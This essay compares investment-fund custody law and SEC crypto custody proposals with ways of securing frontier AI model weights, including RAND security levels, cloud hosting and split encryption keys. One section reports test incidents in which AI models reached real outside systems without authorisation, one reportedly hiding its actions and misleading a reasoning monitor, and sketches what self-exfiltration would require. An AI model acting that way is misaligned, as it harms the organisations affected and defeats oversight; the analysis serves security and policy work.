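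State Street billed about 5,000 registered funds for these messages. $110 million spread evenly over those funds and about 17 years is roughly $1,300 per fund per year. A large fund would have paid more, but few directors would question a bill of this size for sending messages. The false expenses also went into the funds' own records, so their books would have matched State Street's invoices, and somebody would have had to ask SWIFT what it charged to discover the markup.

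The 2019 settlement consisted of $48.78 million in repayments with interest and a $40 million penalty, as Financial Advisor's *The SEC Fines State Street $88 Million for Markups* reports. According to Jaeger in the trade publication Compliance Week, State Street also agreed in May 2021 to pay a $115 million criminal penalty under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on prosecuting a company that meets their conditions.

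State Street had faced a case of this kind before. A fund that buys Japanese shares needs yen, and often gets them from its custodian. In 2016 the SEC found that State Street had misled its fund clients about how it priced these currency trades. The head of the SEC's Boston office objected to "overreaching by the very banks hired to safeguard their assets". The bank had to give up $75 million and pay $17.4 million in interest and a $75 million penalty.

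Nobody stole a portfolio in either case, and the overcharges were tiny compared with the $32 trillion that State Street had in custody in 2019. Still, a custodian has its own interests, and its clients rarely watch it as closely as they watch the adviser. A custodian of model weights could do more harm than overcharging its clients. Its employees could copy the weights, or it could sell computing services to one of the developer's rivals. It would need its own outside inspector with the right to see its costs and access logs.

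### A weekend update at BNY Mellon

On Saturday, August 22, 2015, the software company SunGard changed the operating system on which it ran InvestOne, a fund accounting program. BNY Mellon, a New York bank now called BNY, used InvestOne to calculate the net asset values of its clients' funds. The change corrupted both the program and its backup, according to FinTech Futures' *BNY Mellon ‘back to normal’ today after SunGard system outage*.

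On Monday BNY Mellon could not produce normal prices for about 1,200 funds belonging to 66 clients, according to figures the National Law Review attributes to the bank's chief executive. Kerber and McLaughlin (2015) reported in *Massachusetts regulator investigates BNY Mellon fund pricing snafu* that the failure disrupted pricing for more than $400 billion in assets. The bank needed more than a week to catch up fully.

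The outage came in a week when stock markets were falling sharply, so an investor who redeemed at an out-of-date price could have gained at the other investors' expense, as the market timers had. BNY Mellon calculated prices by other methods during the outage and said it knew of no investor losses, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BNY Mellon Agrees to Pay $3M to Resolve Massachusetts Securities Division Investigation*.

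BNY Mellon paid $3 million to settle with Massachusetts. The state's securities regulator found that the bank had subcontracted the calculations and had no plan for what to do if the subcontractor could not perform them (Reuters, *BNY Mellon to pay $3 million after Massachusetts probe of funds glitch*). Calculating a fund's value is a separate service from custody, and no securities went missing. But large custodians often sell both services, and dozens of fund companies all depended on the same program, though each had made a sensible choice of supplier.

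### A few very large custodians

BNY reported that it held or administered about $52 trillion of clients' assets at the end of 2024, and State Street reported about $47 trillion. Each total was well above the value of all US mutual funds because it also included the assets of pension funds, insurers and foreign clients. The totals can overlap, since one bank may keep the accounts for assets that another has in custody. JPMorgan and Citigroup also run very large custody businesses.

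A large custodian can spread the cost of its systems and its links to foreign markets over thousands of clients, and it has more capital to pay for its mistakes. But a fund company that is unhappy with its custodian has few others to choose from, and regulators may hesitate to punish a bank so severely that its clients have to leave.

Custody of frontier model weights would probably be at least as concentrated, because few organisations could both protect such files and supply the computers to run them. When a large fund custodian fails, its clients may face delays and wrong prices, but a break-in at a custodian that stored the weights of several developers could give a thief all of their models. Giving several custodians complete copies of one model's weights would not solve the problem, since a thief would need to break into only one.

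A bad custodian of model weights would also be harder to replace. The Luxembourg judge could order UBS to hand over Luxalpha's remaining assets within a day, and UBS no longer had them after the transfer. A custodian of weights could hand them over and secretly keep a copy.

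## Custody of crypto assets

A custodian that hands over the secret key to a crypto asset can quietly keep a copy, and a custodian of model weights could do the same. This makes crypto the nearest precedent in fund law for holding weights. Since 2023, the SEC and its staff have tried three times to settle who may hold these keys for investors. The latest attempt, a proposal of October 1, 2026, would sometimes let the adviser hold them.

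### Holding a coin by knowing a number

A crypto asset such as bitcoin exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It has no certificate and no central register of owners. Bitcoin's ledger, which anyone can read, shows how many coins are at each address. An address works much like an account number and has a matching private key, a secret number far too long to guess.

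Say an adviser wants to send 2 of a client's 10 coins to a buyer. The adviser's software writes an instruction to move 2 coins from the client's address to the buyer's, then uses the private key to add a digital signature. The computers on the network check that the signature matches the client's address and that the address has at least 2 coins. If so, they add the transfer to the ledger, which leaves 8 coins at the client's address.

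The network does not check who made the signature. An employee who has photographed the key can sign transactions just as the firm can, even while the firm's copy is still in its safe. If the employee sends the coins away, usually no bank or depository can reverse the transfer, so the firm would have to get the coins back from whoever received them.

National Law Review describes crypto custody as mainly bookkeeping, because there is no physical asset to guard and the blockchain records the balances. But the custodian also has to keep the private key secret, which is much harder to audit. An accountant can confirm that the custodian has the key by asking it to sign a test message, but no test can prove that nobody else has a copy. The SEC acknowledged in 2023, in a passage quoted by the law firm DWT (2023), that a custodian may struggle to demonstrate exclusive control of something that anyone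 with the key can transfer.

### The 2023 proposal and the 2025 letter

The custody rule for advisers, which the SEC tightened after Madoff, covers clients' money and securities. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, many crypto advisers argued that their coins were neither, and that they therefore did not have to use a qualified custodian such as a bank. The SEC thought the rule probably covered most crypto assets, but Commissioner Hester Peirce wrote in February 2025 that most were probably not securities. Another commissioner, Uyeda (2025), cited both views at an SEC meeting on crypto custody.

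The SEC (2023) proposed replacing the custody rule with a "safeguarding" rule that would also have covered any other positions in a client's account, including crypto. This would have made the argument largely irrelevant.

The proposal also defined possession of a coin. According to JD Supra, a custodian would have had "possession or control" if its keys ensured that the adviser could not transfer the coin without the custodian's involvement. If the adviser and the custodian each had the complete key, the custodian would fail this test, because the adviser could act alone. If each had one part of the key and a transfer needed both, the custodian would seem to pass, even though it could not transfer the coin alone either.

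A similar test for model weights would be whether the developer can run the model without the custodian. The answer would be hard to verify, since a developer could hide a copy of the weights.

DWT objected that the 2023 proposal put significant hurdles in front of state-chartered trust companies, which were among the firms offering to hold crypto. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, according to the law firm Bressler (2026).

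It had been unclear whether a state trust company that specialised in crypto counted as a bank under the custody rules. On September 30, 2025, the SEC's staff responded with a no-action letter, as it had done for corporate loans in 2021. The staff said it would not recommend enforcement against advisers or registered funds that used such a company to hold crypto, and the cash needed to trade it, if they met certain conditions. Before hiring the company, and every year afterwards, the adviser or fund must make inquiries and have reasonable grounds to believe that the state has authorised the company to do this work, according to the law firm Dechert (2025).

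Akin Gump's *SEC Allows State-Chartered Trust Companies to Serve as Crypto Custodians* covers the other main conditions. The adviser or fund must review the trust company's audited accounts and an accountant's report on its internal controls. The custody contract must require the company to keep customers' coins apart from its own and forbid it to lend or pledge them without consent. The adviser or fund must also disclose the risks and, as Carlton Fields explains, reasonably determine that the arrangement is in the best interest of the client, or of the fund and its shareholders.

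Morgan Lewis (2025) reports that Peirce called the letter an "encouraging development" that cleared up a "regulatory gray zone", while another commissioner, Caroline Crenshaw, sharply criticised it. The letter's conditions should help a fund avoid a careless or insolvent custodian. They would give less protection against an employee who copies a key and waits to use it, because the copy would not appear in the accounts and might not appear in the control report. The letter is also only a staff position, which the staff can withdraw.

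### When an adviser could hold the keys

The SEC put custody back on its agenda in July 2026 and sent a draft for White House review on August 25, according to Paul Hastings. The proposal followed on October 1. Comments are open until December 7, according to *SEC Extends Foreign Custody Paperwork* (2026), a page on a federal rule-tracking site. The terms could therefore still change.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argued that the existing rules largely predate the internet and give advisers and funds no clear legal way to hold crypto. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo, adds that custodians may not be ready to hold a new coin until many months after its launch. Until then, an adviser whose client wants the coin has no custodian to hold it.

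The SEC would let the adviser hold the keys in these cases. It calls this self-custody, although crypto investors normally use the word for owners who keep their own keys. Even an adviser that holds only part of a key would have self-custody, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), an opinion piece that describes the proposed terms in detail. Its author owns bitcoin and distrusts the government's record on money, but credits the SEC where the proposal would help investors.

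The adviser would first have to determine in writing that no qualified custodian was available, and then repeat the finding every quarter. For example, if no bank or trust company could hold a coin when it launched in January, the adviser could make the finding, buy the coin for clients and keep the keys. It would repeat the finding in April and July. If a trust company started to accept the coin in September, the adviser could no longer truthfully make the finding in October.

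The weakness is that the adviser would decide in its own case whether a qualified custodian exists, even though the SEC accepts that using one lowers the risk of misappropriation. An adviser that wanted to keep the keys could set very high standards for an acceptable custodian. The cost of meeting the other conditions would discourage some advisers from keeping the keys, but probably not a large one that trades constantly.

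A developer could likewise find every quarter that no outside institution was able to protect and run its model, and for now it might well be right. Under rule 17f-5, a fund's board or its delegate must assess the arrangement before the fund leaves assets with a foreign bank, and then monitor it, as *SEC Extends Foreign Custody Paperwork* describes. A board with independent members could make the finding about an AI custodian instead of the developer, although it would need technical advice from people outside the developer.

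### Two people, separate addresses and an outside accountant

An adviser with self-custody would have to document its expertise and have two people authorise every transaction. Rule 17f-2 has required two people at the vault for decades, but the fund relies on its staff and the vault's guards to follow it. With many crypto assets, the adviser can build the requirement into the address, so that the network rejects any transfer with only one signature. The protection is weaker if the firm keeps one complete key on a server and asks two employees to click a button, because an engineer with access to the server could bypass them both. Even a properly built system can fail if an intruder changes the destination that the two employees see.

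The adviser would also have to keep each client's coins at addresses it uses for nobody else. The SEC did the opposite for shares in 2003, when it stopped requiring custodians to segregate each fund's holdings. With separate addresses, the public ledger shows which client's address has lost coins, so nobody has to rely on the adviser's records to divide up a shared pool.

Every quarter, clients would receive a statement with their blockchain address and a suggestion that they compare the balance with the blockchain, an independent record of a kind that Madoff's clients did not have.

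The comparison would not catch an adviser that gave two clients the same address or listed a stranger's address, because each client would still see the right number of coins there. Someone would need to compare all the clients' statements and make the adviser prove that it had the keys. The proposal requires an outside accountant to report on the adviser's internal controls, and that accountant is well placed to make both checks.

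Clients would also have to agree in writing that their coins were financial assets under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that governs most indirectly held shares. The adviser would become a securities intermediary, a firm that holds such assets for others. The coins would not belong to the adviser, and its creditors generally could not take them if it went bankrupt. Bureaucracy Times objects that the client gets only a claim against the adviser, when real control requires the key. That is a fair objection about theft, but if the adviser went bankrupt, the client would be much better off with the claim than without it.

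### Registered funds

The proposal covers registered investment companies as well as advisers' other clients. *SEC Proposes Framework for Crypto Asset Custody by Advisers and Funds* (2026) reports that it also covers business development companies, which invest mainly in smaller American businesses. The SEC would update fund custody provisions that it has not amended for decades. A rule, instead of a staff letter, would let state trust companies hold funds' crypto, and the SEC would allow self-custody in limited circumstances.

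Atkins says funds would gain a clearer legal path to holding crypto. But *SEC Crypto Custody Proposal Could Unlock Institutional Holdings* (Thompson, 2026) lists important open questions about which assets qualify, self-custody, and staking. Staking means committing coins to help run a blockchain in return for a payment. It complicates custody because the coins earn the payment only if their holder uses them this way, and on some networks the holder can lose part of them by running the software badly. Model weights are an extreme case of the same problem because they are useful only while a model is running.

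Rule 17f-2 probably applies if a fund's adviser can move the fund's coins at will, but it suits keys poorly because an inspection can miss that a key has been copied. If the fund engraved a key on a steel plate and locked the plate in a bank's vault, an accountant making a surprise inspection would find the plate in place even if someone had photographed it a year earlier.

The proposal also tries to treat choosing investments as separate from holding them. Advisers often have discretion to trade for clients without asking first, and the SEC wants to ensure that this discretion alone does not trigger the heavier custody requirements, according to *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (Shaw, 2026).

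### A key share for the client

The SEC considered an arrangement in which the client and the adviser would each hold one share of a split key, so that neither could move the coins without the other. It agreed that this would reduce the risk of unauthorised transfers by the adviser, but still proposed a rule that would bar the adviser from sharing key material with anyone outside the firm, including the client.

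Bureaucracy Times reports three reasons. A client who lost a key share could lose the coins for good. Clients might also protect their shares less carefully than a regulated adviser would. And an adviser who trades often could miss opportunities while waiting for a client to approve each trade.

The author accepts the first two reasons as concerns about safety but thinks the third only protects the adviser's trading strategy. That is a little unfair to the SEC, because the client hired the adviser to trade and would bear the loss from a missed sale. Still, the third reason is a good argument for letting clients choose, but it only weakly supports forbidding the arrangement to a client who plans to hold the same coins for ten years.

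A third share, held by a bank, could deal with the risk of loss. If any two of the three shares could move the coins, a client who lost their share would not lose the coins. But the adviser and the bank could also move the coins without the client, so the client would rely on the bank to refuse.

For model weights, an independent institution would have to take the client's place, since the public cannot hold a key share. The SEC's worry about careless clients would mostly disappear, because a regulator could impose security standards on the institution. Delay would be a minor problem, and might even be welcome, when the decision was whether to publish the weights, but it would be a serious problem if the institution had to approve every server restart in a service with millions of users. The developer would also need protection against a lost share, which could leave it unable to read its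 own encrypted model.

### What the proposal would cost

The SEC estimates the costs it could put in dollars at about $4.06 billion over ten years, in present value at a discount rate of 3 percent, or $3.45 billion at 7 percent, which gives less weight to later years. Either figure is equivalent to a little under $500 million a year. The benefits it could measure are worth about $1.5 million at 3 percent and $1.3 million at 7 percent over the same ten years.

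Those figures leave out the rule's main benefit, which the SEC says it could not quantify: access for investors who want to hold crypto through advisers and funds. Without that benefit, the rule could not be justified, because its costs would be more than 2,600 times its benefits. Asset Servicing Times' *US SEC proposes amendments for custody of cryptoassets rules* also lists wider investor choice among the proposal's aims. Advisers could avoid the largest cost by not taking custody themselves, so much of the total depends on how many take custody.

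The largest of these costs is for adviser self-custody, at about $434,000 a year per adviser. An adviser charging 1 percent a year would need $43.4 million of clients' crypto to cover it. Based on the SEC's estimates, that is nearly three times the cost for a fund that holds its own securities under rule 17f-2. A frontier AI developer could easily afford it, but the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of protecting model weights, which are far larger than a crypto key that fits on a slip of paper.

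### A copied key and a copied model

When a thief copies the key to a crypto address, the thief and the owner can both sign transfers, but they cannot both spend the same coins. If the network records the thief's transfer first, it will reject the owner's because the address is empty. The owner can see on the public ledger when the coins left and which address received them, and investigators can often follow them from there.

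If ten thieves copy a model's weights, they can all run the model at the same time on their own machines, and no ledger records this. The developer may never learn of the copying unless it finds signs in its network logs or notices a rival service that behaves suspiciously like its own model.

Using a key also exposes less than using a model does. A custodian can keep a key inside a device that produces signatures without revealing it, and holders of key shares can sign together without assembling the full key. Each new transfer therefore needs their approval. To run a model, however, a machine must hold the weights in usable form. If the key holders approve this once and whoever controls the machine manages to copy the weights, the key holders' later refusals will not affect that copy.

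If an owner suspects that someone has copied a key, and the thief has not yet moved the coins, the owner can move them to a new address with a new key, leaving the old key with access only to an empty address. A developer cannot protect stolen model weights this way, because encrypting its own files again under a new key does not stop the stolen copy from running.

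## Who holds frontier model weights now

A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of its model, so it has to prevent the theft. Frontier developers still write and enforce most of the rules about who may access their weights. The machines that store and run the weights often belong to a cloud company, which may also own shares in the developer.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of this problem uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The scale has five levels, each named for the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional criminals who make a moderate effort. The higher levels require much more:

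| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central storage; approval by several people for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them | 2 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; encryption while the model runs; vetting of investors | 4 |
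| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. A first draft of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

The experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought so small a number was unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests giving staff restricted software that would let a researcher, for example, test how a model answers questions without being able to copy its files.

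Limits on outgoing data slow theft because the weight files are so large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives a security team time to notice. But a popular model has to send out data all day. A service that produced a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send out 4 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers could copy the whole file in six days. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits, with some considering them very useful and easy to tolerate, and others thinking they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt normal work.

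### What the developers claim

Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025 when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. It announced that two people must authorise access to the weights, and that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The standard it was aiming for did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted the company or by its most sophisticated insiders.

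Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI set its own "High" security standard in 2025 instead of adopting a RAND level. These documents describe what the companies intend to do at a given level of danger, which is weaker evidence than a test of what they have done.

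The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. If they are right, either company could probably keep out a criminal gang but could not count on keeping out skilled government hackers.

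The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy even if the main system is well protected.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the use of internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's security could be better or worse than its policy. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking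 its own framework, but the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), and vague commitments make violations even harder to prove.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini in the cloud

Google develops the Gemini models and runs them in its own data centres. In fund law terms, this is self-custody, because no outside institution controls access to the weights by the people who make decisions about Gemini.

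OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers from early on. In a statement that VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI called Microsoft its "technology partner" and said that third parties used its most capable models through an API, so that the weights "remain controlled". Microsoft also sells access to GPT models from its Azure cloud, so its machines hold the weights to serve its own customers as well as OpenAI.

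Anthropic sells Claude directly, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell it to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Sales through these three companies made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, the service through which it sells access to Claude and other models, has described something close to custody. The developer delivers a model, and Amazon copies it into accounts that its own staff run and the developer cannot enter. This keeps the developer from reading what Amazon's customers type, but it doesn't restrict how the developer uses the model, because the developer still has its own copies. A mutual fund's adviser, by contrast, has no second portfolio to use if the custodian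 refuses an order.

Anthropic also rents computers from these companies for its own work. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Lichtenberg gives the two largest commitments as about $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, payable whether or not Anthropic uses the machines. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which develops AI models itself. According to Your AI Reference (2026), CNBC found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in Memphis.

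Using several suppliers protects Anthropic if one fails or raises its prices. But any data centre that runs Claude needs the weights, so each new supplier adds another place from which someone could steal them. A developer that rents its machines also cannot put several of RAND's measures in place alone, such as guards at the building and hardware limits on outgoing data.

### Whether a host could refuse an order

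Like a fund's custodian, a cloud company checks who is giving an instruction, for instance with a password or a security key, but does not normally judge whether the instruction is wise. A custodian, however, works for the fund, whose board can tell it to stop accepting the adviser's orders. The cloud company's client is the developer, so there is no separate owner of the weights who could override the developer.

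A contract could change this by requiring the cloud company to wait for outside approval before letting the developer publish a model. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its stock market filing in October 2026, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists their contents. They include five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, and a chip lease. Large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out. The list has no general hosting contract, so the exhibits don't show whether any host may, or must, refuse an instruction about the weights.

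Cloud companies have some power to stop serving a customer. Amazon's standard terms let it suspend an account that endangers its systems or other people, although a customer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated different terms. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their contract on 90 days' notice. By withdrawing its computers, a host could badly disrupt a service with millions of users, but it could do little to prevent an open-weight release, since the developer could upload the files from elsewhere.

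The law could give hosts a duty that their contracts don't. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that the United States ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. He expects people to need either a large cloud company to run such a model or a site like Hugging Face, where developers publish weights, to download it. American law can reach both. He concedes that it cannot easily reach foreign data centres, and he would seek agreements with China and other countries to close that gap. Such a law would apply after publication, when copies might already be abroad. It would be more effective if hosts had to check for approval before publication, while only the developer and its suppliers had copies.

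### Hosts that own part of the developer

When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. Lichtenberg values the stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price. Amazon also has notes that it could convert into shares under certain conditions, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. Microsoft bought shares in a private sale alongside the offering. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in November 2025, when Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure. Microsoft has a much larger stake in OpenAI, of which it owned about 27 percent after a reorganisation in October 2025.

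Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that companies file before selling shares to the public, describes the holders of this class of stock as mainly "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google therefore cannot elect directors, but they still gain or lose with Anthropic's share price. If Amazon refused to run a new Claude model and Anthropic's value fell by 1 percent as a result, Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion on its stake, as well as its fees from selling the model.

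Amazon and Google also have a reason to do the opposite, because they sell competing models. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that Amazon would "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It adds that they might prioritize their own computing needs or learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them compete.

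A cloud company's decision about a dangerous model would therefore be hard to trust. If it refused to run the model, the developer could accuse it of sabotaging a rival, and if it agreed, critics could say it was protecting its investment. Fund law can require access limits and surprise examinations when a custodian has ties to the adviser, but those requirements don't apply to a cloud company holding the weights of a developer it partly owns.

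### Keeping the weights of retired models

A custodian has to preserve assets as well as guard them. Developers retire old models because running them for a shrinking number of users is expensive, and they could then delete the weights. Researchers could no longer repeat experiments on a deleted model, and users who preferred it could never get it back.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all models it releases or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through its full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company cites the models' possible welfare as one reason for the promise and hopes to make old models available again, according to its *Model deprecations* page. The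 blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other developers.

The promise is cheap to keep, since storing a two-terabyte model at two cents per gigabyte a month costs about $480 a year. Its weakness is that it is tied to the company's lifetime. Lehman Brothers' creditors could not claim its funds' portfolios, but a developer's creditors could claim its weights because the developer owns them. An outside institution that held a copy in trust could outlast the developer, but the extra copy would give thieves one more target.

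Outsiders also have to take the developer's word that it still has the files. A cryptographic technique called proof of retrievability would let them check. When the developer archives a model, it divides the file into numbered blocks and publishes a short fingerprint calculated from them. Every few months a checker picks some blocks at random. The developer must send back the result of a calculation it can do correctly only if it has those blocks, and the checker tests the result against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

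If 1 percent of the blocks are missing, a check of 300 random blocks has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing block. Smaller losses are harder to detect, but the developer can add redundant data to the archive in advance so that it can rebuild a few lost blocks from the rest.

The proof cannot establish that the original file was the right one, so a developer could register and preserve a file full of zeros. An auditor would have to check the archived file at the start, for instance by running it and comparing its answers with those of the released model. Later checks could run without the auditor and, unlike a deposit with an outside institution, would not require another copy of the file.

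### Thieves and insiders

An outside thief may break into a developer's systems or pretend to be an employee, so RAND expects many defences against insiders, such as approval by more than one person, to work against intruders as well. Insiders at risk of bribery or blackmail include the cloud company's staff, who may have physical access to the machines. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

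Some competitors can imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In September 2026 American security agencies said that six firms based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The result is usually an imperfect imitation, but a custodian could keep the original weights perfectly secure and never detect the copying. Limiting how many questions each customer may ask is a better defence, and whoever runs the service sets those limits.

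A rival can also learn how a developer trained its model and build its own. A later RAND report explains that this knowledge is much harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Models that reached outside systems

Stelling and colleagues define containment as preventing both theft and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control. In 2026 several models got into real outside systems during security tests, which made developers take self-exfiltration more seriously.

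In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. It had given Claude models practice exercises in hacking and told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left them connected. Each model then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which continued despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The company found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no attempt to hide what the models had done and no goal beyond the exercises.

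The security firm Irregular ran the test environment in the first three cases, according to Anthropic's original disclosure in July. MacCarthy reports that a mistake by the same firm let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reach another company's systems. Expert contractors can make basic errors, and so could an outside custodian of weights.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. MacCarthy adds that the model tried to hide its actions when it was discovered.

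Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the fourth incident. The company found it in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation it had asked to investigate. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. People look more carefully at records they have to show to somebody else, and fund law relies on a similar effect when it requires a check by an outside accountant.

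In these four incidents, models reached outside systems, but Anthropic does not describe any of them copying weights out. In a test like this, the model usually works on a machine set up for the exercise, while its weights are stored on separate servers that send out only its output. To escape with its weights, the model would have to get into those servers, send terabytes of data past the limits on outgoing traffic, and find enough chips elsewhere to run on. Breaking into companies takes some of the same skills as the first step, but the other two would still be substantial obstacles.

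Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's repeated statements that the model was in a simulation. A limit on outgoing data, by contrast, works however the model describes its actions.

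## Encrypted weights with keys held by a third party

Developers and their cloud companies keep frontier weights on machines that their own staff run. An outside institution could control a model's use without taking over those machines or storing the weights. The developer would encrypt the weights file, and the institution would hold the secret key needed to read it. A two-terabyte file stays about the same size when encrypted with a widely used cipher such as AES-256, while the key is only 32 bytes long. The institution would therefore need a very secure place to store the key, but no data centre. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not run the model without the key.

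### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a cloud company's machines, with an independent institution holding the key. The developer's software creates a random key, encrypts the weights with it and sends the key to the institution. The developer then deletes its copies of the key and the unencrypted weights. The encrypted file can be kept on ordinary storage.

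Running the model requires chips with a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to hide the program and data inside it from the rest of the machine and from the cloud company's administrators. Before releasing the key, the institution needs evidence that the key will go to such an area and that the software running there is approved. The chip supplies this evidence in a signed report called an attestation.

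When the machine requests the key, the institution replies with a random number that it will use only once. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint. The chip puts the fingerprint and the random number into a report and signs it with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number prevents anyone from reusing a report made before the software changed.

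The institution checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software, and confirms that the manufacturer still vouches for the chip. The report also contains a public key that the protected area has just created. The institution uses it to encrypt the model's key and sends back the result, which only the holder of the matching private key can read. Someone who forwarded a genuine report from another machine would not have that private key, so they could not read the model's key.

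The protected area opens the message, decrypts the weights into memory and starts answering customers. Its permission lasts for a fixed time, say 24 hours. Before it expires, the machine must send a new attestation and request a renewal. If the institution refuses, the software stops answering and erases the key and the decrypted weights.

The institution cannot erase anything on the machine directly. It relies on the approved software to do that, and on a clock that the machine's operator cannot turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how to build rules into AI chips, lists a reliable clock among the requirements. The institution also has to review the software before approving it, because a fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program can export weights, they can leave the machine even when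 every attestation is correct.

### Splitting the key

A single institution with the whole key could lose it, or a corrupt employee could hand it over. Key splitting, which the SEC considered for crypto assets, deals with both risks. It divides the key into shares, and a minimum number of shareholders must cooperate to recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

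Suppose the key is the number 11. All the arithmetic uses the modulus 17, which means adding or subtracting 17 until the result lies between 0 and 16. For example, 21 becomes 4 and −12 becomes 5. Whoever creates the key picks a random number, here 5, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 11 + 5x

The key is the line's value at x = 0, which stays secret. The three shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

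- f(1) = 11 + 5 = 16
- f(2) = 11 + 10 = 21, which becomes 4
- f(3) = 11 + 15 = 26, which becomes 9

Two points are enough to fix a line, so any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0.

| Shares combined | Slope | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First (16) and second (4) | 4 − 16 = −12, which becomes 5 | 16 − 5 = 11 |
| Second (4) and third (9) | 9 − 4 = 5 | 4 − 10 = −6, which becomes 11 |
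| First (16) and third (9) | 9 − 16 = −7, which becomes 10; half of that is 5 | 16 − 5 = 11 |

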